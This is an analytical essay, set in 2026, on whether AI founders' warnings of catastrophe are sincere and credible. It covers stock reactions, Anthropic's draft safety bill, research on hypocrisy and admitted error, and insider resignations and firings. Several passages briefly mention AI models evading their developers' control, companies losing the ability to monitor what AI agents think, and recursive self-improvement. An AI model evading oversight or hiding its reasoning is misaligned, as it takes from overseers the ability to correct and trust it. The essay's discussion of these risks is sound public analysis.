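Investors reacted badly to Amodei's September essay. On the Monday after it appeared, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year.

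The fall in AI stocks is evidence against the advertising explanation, but weaker evidence than it looks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares, so the fall mostly hit their suppliers. Investors in those companies were reacting to a possible slowdown, which threatens chip sales, and not to the claim that AI is powerful. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown, and analysts pointed out that companies could keep selling their current models during a pause. Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic was going ahead with its own listing. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile opinion column by Wilcox (2026), put the company's valuation at about $1.5 trillion. But Anthropic's revenue had passed $11.5 billion in a single quarter, and a company growing that fast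 could fetch a high price with or without warnings.

The behaviour of other technology companies is harder to reconcile with the advertising explanation. If predictions of catastrophe sold AI, the largest sellers should have made them too, but for years most of them did the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of AI that matches humans across the board, though by September 2026 he had backed the call for a slower pace. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who probably gains more than anyone when companies race to build AI, was still dismissing doomsday scenarios as unfounded that month. One possible reply is that young companies have to stand out, while established ones do not. That would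 account for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would also mean that most of the industry expected to do better by reassuring people.

Founders have also lost goodwill because of their warnings. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes them as baffled that people believed them.

People who attack the warnings often have interests of their own. Huang sells AI chips, and Sacks has invested in Facebook and SpaceX, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. SpaceX and Facebook's owner, Meta, both compete with Anthropic in AI. Audiences may not correct for critics' interests as readily as they do for founders'. In three Australian experiments with just over 100 people each, a critic's vested interest affected whether students believed a scientific claim, but made little difference to the other two groups.

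### Whether they distract

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction explanation by exposing people to different accounts of AI's dangers, including predictions of doom, and measuring their concern about present harms. Hoes, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, said the 10,800 participants consistently put current threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of extinction. They remained concerned about these threats after the apocalyptic warnings. Hoes qualified the finding in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

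That result concerns what individuals worry about, but Shoker's complaint is at least partly about how journalists, officials and companies spend their time, which a survey experiment cannot measure. Time in a congressional hearing is limited, while a person's capacity for worry apparently is not limited in the same way. The experiment also cannot show whether founders intend to change the subject, since they could try and fail.

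### What founders said before they had companies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that all three explanations are plainly false, partly because people with nothing to sell are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known examples, and in a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. A listener can therefore disregard the founders entirely and still hear the same warning from others. Yann LeCun, by contrast, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is not worried.

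Alexander's other main argument is that the founders' fears are older than their companies. On 27 October 2013, Amodei debated strategy at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, and others. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that OpenAI's executives form a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money.

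The proposals of September 2026 are recognisably the same idea. Amodei cannot have invented the fear to sell a product that nobody had built, so his early statements are strong evidence that he is sincere, but much weaker evidence that he is right. He spent 2013 debating superintelligence with people who already feared it, so he can be suspected of knowing only one side, and thirteen years of consistency do nothing to remove that suspicion. Still, people seem to forgive long-held opinions more easily than financial interests. In Barrios and colleagues' survey, public trust fell by 19% when people learned that an author had already written a book in favour of one side, compared with an average fall of 34% for economic findings.

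Altman's record is less clear. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI later that year as an organisation devoted to making AI safe, so the warning also helped to explain why people should support it. In early 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". By that November, when ChatGPT was a commercial success, he was saying that he did not think humanity would go extinct, and in an essay the following year the only specific downside he named was upheaval in the labour market. In September 2026 he called the risk of extinction "unacceptable". His public statements are consistent with his having changed his mind as the evidence changed, but also with a sceptic's view that he warned while he needed donors and idealistic researchers and reassured people once he had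 customers.

### Who gains from the rules

Even if Amodei is sincere, the rules he asks for could favour Anthropic, just as an insincere founder could propose a good law. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that industry could steer AI safety rules to its own advantage, and its argument does not depend on the advocates being insincere. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues by comparison that if the makers of new drugs wrote the approval process for cheap copies, they could make it so costly that no copies reached the market. Patients would be no better off if those makers sincerely believed in drug safety. Unlike a motive, a proposed rule is open to inspection, so anyone can check who would have to comply, who would be exempt, and which existing laws it would cancel.

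Anthropic's policy positions don't fit well with the simplest account of regulatory capture, in which the company uses safety rules to crush start-ups. Its June 2026 framework covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those rules would apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors. In 2025 Anthropic was also the only major AI company to support California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to be open about safety and protects whistleblowers.

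Commercial interest is much harder to separate from concern about safety when a warning involves Chinese companies or open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Wilcox points out that Amodei has lobbied for limits on chip exports to China. A Hindustan Times column describes his call for a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs, as a request to ban competitors that are bad for business. Both a person who feared the spread of dangerous models and a person who wanted fewer rivals would want these measures.

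Sacks's challenge to founders to slow down alone or be exposed as insincere has the same problem. A sincere founder who thinks less careful rivals would overtake him and a founder who wants a cartel both have good reason to want everyone to slow down together. Without waiting for a law, OpenAI paused training for a time and Anthropic committed to outside monitors, though both kept building AI.

The best evidence of what Anthropic wanted from Congress appeared on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported that the company had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack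 or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also override some state laws, including some of California's.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) lends Shoker's complaint some support, objecting that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count. The magazine adds that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The angriest criticism came from people who share Amodei's fears. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the company's policy team had put business interests ahead of safety, and judged the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress.

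These critics accuse Anthropic of asking for too little regulation, while Sacks accuses it of asking for too much, and they cannot both be right about the same bill. A company that exaggerated the danger to burden its rivals should have asked for heavy rules, but the rules in this draft are light. The draft better fits a different kind of self-interest, in which a company expects regulation and wants it to be mild, uniform and hard to enforce.

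The weak enforcement also has a less damning explanation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways, pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still not trust the president with emergency powers over AI companies. Anthropic had recent cause for distrust, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

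*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics. He said that the draft would leave states free to protect children and whistleblowers and would preserve state common law on liability. If so, it would not replace product liability with an approval process, which Sacks had accused the companies of wanting. Cimino promised to make the wording on state laws clearer, and said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit the states. He also said that the draft translated the June framework into legal language, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. The draft is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists thought Congress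 might accept than of how much danger Amodei expects.

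## Does it matter whether warners act on their own warning?

While Anthropic was lobbying Congress, it kept building more capable models, and so did OpenAI. In his resignation post, Jacob Coxon addressed the common response to founders' warnings: "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" (Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) reproduces part of the post.) The question implies that the founders are hypocrites. Psychologists have measured how much hypocrisy damages a speaker's credibility, and some of the best evidence concerns climate scientists, whom critics often attack for their own energy use.

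### Advice from people who do not follow it

In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked about 3,000 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised people to fly less and save energy at home. According to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016), the researcher flew all over the world in some versions of the story and had a large house that used a lot of energy in others. Participants rated their agreement with six statements, such as that the researcher's advocacy was sincere, and their answers gave a credibility score from −1 to +1. A follow-up paper, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019), reports that the score averaged 0.55 for a researcher who used little energy at home and 0.00 for one who used a lot.

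Participants minded a researcher's wasteful home more than frequent flying. *No One's Perfect*, in Behavioral Scientist, points out that flying adds much more to a researcher's carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that people excuse flights as part of the job. If so, audiences judge a behavior more by whether it looks like a free choice than by how much harm it does.

In the follow-up, 3,646 people read about a researcher who also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. When the researcher used a lot of energy at home, their credibility fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Support for most of the policies also fell, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, though support for renewable energy, the most popular policy, hardly changed. Credibility therefore fell by 22% of the length of its scale, and support for most of the policies by about 5%. The 22% is probably inflated, because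 one of the six statements used to measure credibility was that the researcher's behaviour matched the advice, and anyone who had understood the story had to disagree with it. That statement alone could lower the score by up to 0.33.

In *Credibility, communication, and climate change*, Sparkman and Attari (2020) compared experts with ordinary people. Their 2,204 American participants read about Katherine Branner, described as either a leading scientist or a neighbour, who recommends a renewable electricity plan. She describes her own life as unsustainable (she eats a lot of meat and has not signed up for the plan), somewhat sustainable, or highly sustainable (no meat, cheese or flights). Participants rated her credibility from −1 to +1 and their own interest in the plan from 1 to 5.

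| Branner's way of life | Credibility as expert | Credibility as neighbour | Interest, from expert | Interest, from neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.57 | 2.87 |
| Somewhat sustainable | 0.56 | 0.59 | 3.08 | 3.05 |
| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

Living unsustainably lowered the expert's scores on both measures more than the neighbour's. Exemplary behaviour did no better than fairly good behaviour, perhaps because people feel judged by someone who behaves much better than they do. Dong et al. (2021) found that people also judge hypocrisy more harshly in someone they consider competent, even in an unrelated field, because they assume it is deliberate and self-interested. Technology founders should expect this harsher judgement, since the public tends to see them as highly competent.

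The participants in the two later studies were younger and more liberal than the American public, and they reported what they intended to do, not what they did. The studies also tested whether people would take advice or back a policy, not whether they would believe a claim that something is dangerous. A researcher's large house does not affect whether the climate is changing, but it may affect what people infer. Sparkman and Attari cite an experiment in which people in a room filling with smoke tended to assume that nothing was urgent when others did not react. An audience may likewise infer from a warner's inaction that the warner is not really alarmed.

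### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argue that people resent hypocrites because their condemnation of others gives a false impression of their own conduct. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the experiments. In the first, 619 participants read about wrongdoing such as cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned it, but only when they did not know how that character behaved. In a later study, participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of someone who simply lied about doing it. When people condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it, participants judged them no more harshly than people who did it and said nothing. Admitting to a different, equally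 serious fault did not soften participants' judgment.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman build AI openly, which makes them look more like the characters who admitted what they did. But those characters were confessing to a fault, while founders say building is the right thing to do. That is a more complicated moral position, and research on attitudes to dishonesty, summarised by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, suggests that admitting to moral nuance can count against a person even more than hypocrisy. It is therefore uncertain how far openness protects founders.

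Warners who have ignored their own advice can regain credibility by changing their behavior. In a second experiment by Attari and colleagues, with 1,772 people, a researcher who used to waste energy but had changed was about as credible as one who had always used little. Switching to efficient light bulbs and changing thermostat settings restored credibility about as well as moving to a smaller house and installing solar panels. If audiences judge AI companies in the same way, a brief pause in training could restore much of a company's credibility even if it did little to reduce the danger.

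### The case for building while warning

Elon Musk founded his AI company, xAI, in the year he signed the pause letter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that on 28 August 2026, about a month after Altman had said that developers might need to slow down, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. Yoshua Bengio's main complaint in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that September was that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful.

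Coxon described the defence he had heard at Anthropic. He wrote that employees there understand the danger but believe they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. The argument is that somebody will soon build very powerful AI whatever one company does, and that careless companies will lead if the careful ones stop. A careful company therefore lowers the total risk by staying at the front, even though its own work is dangerous. A founder who accepts this can consistently ask everyone to slow down while refusing to slow down alone, just as a government may propose mutual disarmament but keep its weapons until the other side agrees.

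A climate researcher who supports a carbon tax but lives in a large house could make a similar argument, since one household has no measurable effect on the climate. That argument does not work for founders, because only a handful of companies lead the field and each one's decisions affect how fast the others move.

The main weakness of the argument that a more responsible company should lead is that every competitor can use it. Bengio notes that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy AI morally. At most one of them can be the most careful, and each new entrant gives the others another reason to hurry. Three attempts to put a more responsible company in the lead each added a competitor. Musk and Altman set up OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a safer alternative, and Musk founded xAI as an alternative to both.

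Defenders can reply that a leading company has influence that an outsider lacks. Three rival chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay within a day, and they would have been unlikely to do the same for a professor. But influence justifies building the technology only if the company is willing to use its lead to slow down. Coxon told AFP that Anthropic planned to begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, as early as 2027, and that it should refuse to do so (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026).

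Whether or not the defence succeeds, building is weak evidence of what a founder believes. Suppose that 70% of founders who privately fear a catastrophe would go on building, as would 95% of those who do not. Seeing a founder build should then lower a listener's odds that the fear is real by only about a quarter. Stopping would be much stronger evidence, since hardly anyone would give up a leading AI company without being afraid.

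### What warners have given up

A costly signal is an act that supports a statement because an insincere speaker would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. Its strength depends on how much the speaker gives up and on whether someone who did not mean the warning would have done the same. Four well-known departures differ a good deal in both respects.

| Warner | Gave up or risked | Kept or gained |
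|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Shares he put at about 85% of his family's wealth | The shares, after OpenAI dropped its threat |
| Joseph Rotblat, Manhattan Project, 1944 | A place on the project, and the trust of its security officers | His academic career, and a Nobel Peace Prize 51 years later |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | All his Anthropic shares, two months before he would have owned them | His OpenAI shares |
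| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2023 | A senior post, at the age of 75 | His scientific standing and freedom to speak |

Kokotajlo's signal was the strongest because he risked losing money to stay free to criticise OpenAI. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Someone who only wanted to leave could have signed and kept the shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and he could not have known that OpenAI would reverse the policy once journalists reported it.

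Rotblat sacrificed a lot by leaving the bomb project, but the public learned nothing from it at the time, because he and his superiors agreed to tell colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His case also bears on the founders' defence, since it suggests that people who start building because of a race may keep going after the race is over. Many physicists had joined the project for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up the attempt, he left, while nearly all the others stayed.

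Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before he could have kept any shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He may have given up a great deal, since the company was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading that November, but he still held shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University that month, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether holding them damaged his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes Coxon's answer: "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." A few days later, after being mocked online, he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. Reich had a point about consistency, since Coxon stood to profit from work he condemned. But the shares also gave Coxon a motive to keep quiet, because anything that slowed OpenAI down could make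 them worth less.

Hinton gave up the least by leaving. He had reached retirement age and said this played a part in his decision. Leaving also made him freer to speak, and his credibility rests mainly on his expertise.

Founders can also signal sincerity by giving up wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The pledge weakens the charge that they are building AI to get rich. But they have promised to give the money later, and the gift will be larger if the company is worth more, so the pledge gives them no reason to stop building AI.

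### Why a resignation can still be discounted

Making a personal sacrifice to act on a warning is evidence that the warner is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose half of an AI company's employees would fear a catastrophe if the danger were real, and 30% would fear one even if it were not, because the company hires people who already worry about AI. Learning for certain that one employee sincerely fears a catastrophe then gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise that to about 16%.

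Some people would resign in alarm even if there were little to fear. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed the July 2026 petition made up 8 to 10% of all frontier company employees. That implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. If one in a thousand did so each year, there would be around fifteen such resignations a year, enough for a steady supply of headlines.

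Listeners also have reasons to doubt the particular person. Someone who quarrelled with a manager may describe the company unfairly. Someone who expects to become famous gives up less by leaving than they appear to. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, though he told AFP that the attention had surprised him. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because companies release new models every few months. Even recent knowledge can be narrow. Coxon, a pretraining researcher, told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, and his warning was mainly about where the industry was heading.

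Agreement from current employees answers several of these doubts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed Coxon's claim about what the people building AI believe. He put the chance at over 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Both men had current information and no former employee's grievance, and both took a risk by contradicting companies' usual reassurances about themselves. However, they still work among people who share their fears, so their statements are better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than of whether the staff are right.

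### When the employer disputes the insider's account

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied.

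OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October, in a note that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, but did not explain the further breach.

Barnes and colleagues found that accusing people of misconduct lowers belief in what they say, which makes an accusation an effective reply to an insider. A vague accusation is also hard to rebut. But thezvi concedes that OpenAI may have had sound legal or ethical reasons for leaving out the details, and an employer that really had caught someone leaking might well issue the same statement.

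According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. That history makes a pretext more plausible in 2026 but does not prove there was one.

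While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, so anger at being dismissed cannot explain those opinions. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included keeping frontier models open to monitoring. The dispute was therefore mainly about how the researchers had behaved. Even if Korbak did mishandle sensitive information, that would not affect how hard AI agents are to monitor.

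### Whether safety staff should leave

On the day the three researchers made their case public, Bengio published an open letter to employees of frontier AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. Bengio also has an interest of his own, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and he writes in the letter that it lacks "time, and people like you".

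The dismissed researchers' work supports the case for staying, since METR's investigation depended on people inside OpenAI who could answer its questions. But their dismissal shows how quickly an employer can end that influence. Coxon told his Stanford audience that he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have done more good by staying and working on safety. He had earlier told *Time* magazine that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to do their own work as safely as they could, so staying is poor evidence that someone is not worried.

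If the most worried employees all took Bengio's advice and left, outsiders would find it harder to learn what insiders think. The remaining employees would be the least concerned, so a company could truthfully report that its researchers were calm, while the knowledge of those who had left would become more outdated each month. Joe Benton avoided part of this problem when he left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. An outside evaluator can have up-to-date knowledge without working for the company, but only while the company gives evaluators access. The first request in the dismissed researchers' letter was that OpenAI keep its promise to give them that access.

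## Does admitting error build trust or lose it?

The climate researcher in Attari and colleagues' experiment regained credibility by starting to use less energy. Many people who warn about technology also have to correct something they said. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that computers would soon outdo radiologists, and Sam Altman has taken several positions on whether governments should license AI. Admitting an error shows that a person is honest but also that they have been wrong, so it could raise or lower an audience's trust. Most of the experiments on this question use fictional scientists.

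### When the speaker raises the problem first

Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2016), in *Disclose your flaws!*, gave 91 high-school students a blog post by an invented scientist about a study of a drug meant to improve mental performance. One group read only the post. A second group also read a comment from the blogger warning that the post was too optimistic about how conclusive the results were, and a third read the same comment from a different expert. The students then rated the blogger on the METI trust questionnaire.

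In an experiment described in the slides of a talk by Bromme, *Fraudulent results and failed replications*, students rated a blogger higher on integrity and benevolence when the blogger criticised their own post than when another expert criticised it. Students rated the blogger's expertise significantly lower than they did for the uncriticised post only when the other expert made the criticism. Other researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that admitting an error makes a speaker seem less expert, but the slides report no significant drop in expertise ratings when the blogger did so. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop.

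In a second experiment, with 101 students, the comment gave ethical arguments for and against such drugs. The blogger's average rating for benevolence on the seven-point scale was 3.22 when the other expert raised the arguments, 4.06 when the blogger did, and 4.02 when nobody did. So raising the arguments first protected the blogger's rating but did not improve it.

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) compared admitting a flaw with promising to do better. In the first study, 337 German speakers read an interview with a fictional psychologist, Dr. Romberg. He said either that he now doubted one of his old studies because it had weaknesses, or that it had none and he did not doubt it. Asked about reforms in psychology, such as publishing data and registering research plans in advance, he then said that he would adopt none, some or many of them. Each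 participant read one of the six resulting versions. The table gives the average ratings on six-point scales. The researchers combined integrity and benevolence into one score, and credibility means how far participants expected to believe Romberg's future findings.

| Romberg on his old study | Reforms he will adopt | Expertise | Integrity and benevolence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no doubts | None | 4.00 | 3.44 | 2.83 |
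| Has no doubts | Some | 5.01 | 4.65 | 4.26 |
| Has no doubts | Many | 5.14 | 4.84 | 4.22 |
| Doubts it | None | 4.30 | 3.83 | 2.92 |
| Doubts it | Some | 5.05 | 4.95 | 4.18 |
| Doubts it | Many | 5.22 | 5.06 | 4.32 |

Willingness to reform explained much more of the variation in integrity and benevolence ratings than self-criticism did, with a partial eta squared of .36 compared with .03. This measure is the share of variation that one factor explains after setting aside the other. Willingness to reform also had large effects on ratings of expertise (.23) and credibility (.32), while self-criticism had no significant effect on either. Whether Romberg promised some reforms or many made no significant difference. Participants rated him much lower when he admitted a flaw but refused to change than when he saw nothing wrong with his old study but accepted some reforms.

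Altenmüller and colleagues excluded 184 of the 521 people who finished the study, 105 of them because they could not correctly answer questions about what Romberg had said. Outside a laboratory, many people would also miss or misremember an admission, so its effect there may be even smaller than in the study.

The first study could not show whether self-criticism raised trust or the boast of a flawless study lowered it. A second study, with 365 people, therefore added a version in which the researcher said nothing about doubts. Researchers who denied any doubt averaged 4.23 for integrity and benevolence, those who said nothing averaged 4.79, and those who expressed doubt averaged 5.00. The last two did not differ significantly, so denying doubt lowered trust but expressing it did no harm. A researcher who intended to adopt reforms scored 4.98, compared with 4.38 for one who was undecided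 and 4.03 for one who refused. About 80% of the participants were women and most were students. The researcher only called his findings preliminary, so participants knew of no actual mistake.

### Doubting oneself and doubting the evidence

Intellectual humility is the awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs may be limited or wrong. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with a total of 2,034 people. In one, 317 people read about Susan Moore, an invented scientist working on treatments for long COVID. In one version of the article, a colleague said Moore was not afraid to admit when she didn't yet know something, and in another, that she was not afraid to assert what she knew. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the humble Moore 6.43 for trustworthiness and the assertive one 5.62.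 When the article did not mention humility, they rated her 6.17, which was not significantly lower than the humble version.

In a study of 369 people with a different invented scientist, the humble version did score significantly higher than the neutral one, 6.46 to 5.98. In a third study, of 371 people, 36% asked for information about plant-rich diets after reading about a humble climate scientist, compared with 21% after reading about an arrogant one. But in the two studies with a neutral version, people who read about a humble scientist did not believe the research significantly more than those who read the neutral version.

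The last study tested three ways for a scientist to show humility in an interview about the benefits of a break from social media. The scientist talked about changing their own beliefs and sharing credit, about the limits of the study's methods, or about the limits of its results. A fourth, neutral version contained none of this. None of the three approaches significantly raised the scientist's overall trustworthiness among the 679 participants, perhaps because it was already above 6 out of 7. Belief in the research averaged 5.39 in the neutral version and 5.32 when the scientist was humble about themselves, but fell to 5.02 when they described the limits of the methods and 4.89 when they described the limits of the results.

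Someone who warns about a technology can therefore probably say "I have changed my mind before" without losing much trust, but saying "our tests cannot show how likely this is" will make people less worried, as it should if the tests really are that weak. Some listeners may also conclude that the speaker is not an expert, since researchers writing in Scientific American found that many people assume a true expert "knows all".

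### When everyone already knows about the error

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had repeated a study, either their own or a colleague's, and failed to find the same effect. In the scenario, the original scientist then either wrote online that the effect looked wrong or insisted that it was real. Participants rated the harm to the scientist's reputation from 1 to 5. The average was 2.87 among those who imagined themselves and 2.24 among those who imagined a colleague, so Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the damage. Participants rated the harm lower for a colleague who admitted the error (2.09) than for one who did not (2.38).

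However, the two groups answered different questions. People who imagined their own study predicted what "other scientists" would think, while people who imagined a colleague's study said what they themselves would think. If respondents are harsher in practice than they say, as they may be, the fear is more accurate than it looks. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* also argues that scientists' fears may be well founded, citing an American survey that asked people to judge the same researcher after successful and failed replications.

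Adam Fetterman's team at the University of Houston later tested how the public reacts when scientists admit error. Fickman describes one experiment in *Common*, the university's announcement of the results. About 500 people read an invented news story about a failed replication, in which the original scientist admitted being wrong, stood by the finding or declined to comment. Participants rated the scientist higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence after an admission than after either other response. Fickman also says such admissions increase trust in science generally, but the team's five experiments found no significant direct increase. In one of them, support for funding science was slightly lower after an admission.

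*When You Are Wrong on Facebook, Just Admit It* reports four experiments in which 679 people read an argument about an invented food additive. The person with the weaker case ended by either saying "I was wrong and you were right" or agreeing to disagree. Readers generally thought better of the person who conceded, although one experiment found no significant difference. The paper also describes a 2019 study by Leslie John and colleagues that comes closest to a founder's situation. Entrepreneurs pitched a business idea to a panel that contradicted some of their statements. Those who backed down were more likely to reach the final round, and observers rated them as more competent.

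In the 1970s, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that onlookers thought less of people who admitted they were wrong in a short argument, although their opponents thought more of them. Fetterman and Sassenberg point out that the people who conceded in those studies did so without resisting, so onlookers may have disliked how easily they changed their minds.

### How much an admission should restore

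Bayes' rule helps explain why admitting error sometimes builds trust and sometimes loses it. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or poor (right 40% of the time). A poor forecaster is three times as likely to be wrong (0.6 against 0.2), so after a wrong forecast the odds that the forecaster is good fall from 1:1 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. Suppose also that good forecasters admit 70% of their errors and poor ones 35%. An admission then doubles the odds to 2:3, a probability of 40%, which is still below the original 50%.

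| What the listener knows | Probability that the forecaster is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 50% |
| The forecast was wrong | 25% |
| The forecast was wrong and the forecaster admits it | 40% |
| The forecast was wrong and the forecaster will not admit it | 13% |

An admission raises belief in the forecaster from 25% to 40% if the listener already knows about the error, but lowers it from 50% to 40% if the listener learns of the error only through the admission. The experiments fit this pattern. In Fetterman's experiments, scientists and entrepreneurs gained by conceding errors that others had already exposed. In Koetke's, belief in the research fell when a scientist revealed limits that readers had not known about.

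A speaker who cares only about reputation should therefore admit errors that critics have found and keep quiet about the rest. An unprompted admission is better evidence of honesty because it puts the speaker's reputation at risk. But even after an admitted error, the probability that the forecaster is a good one is below the initial 50%. For it to rise above 50%, good forecasters would have to be more than three times as likely as poor ones to admit an error.

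### When a correction looks like inconsistency

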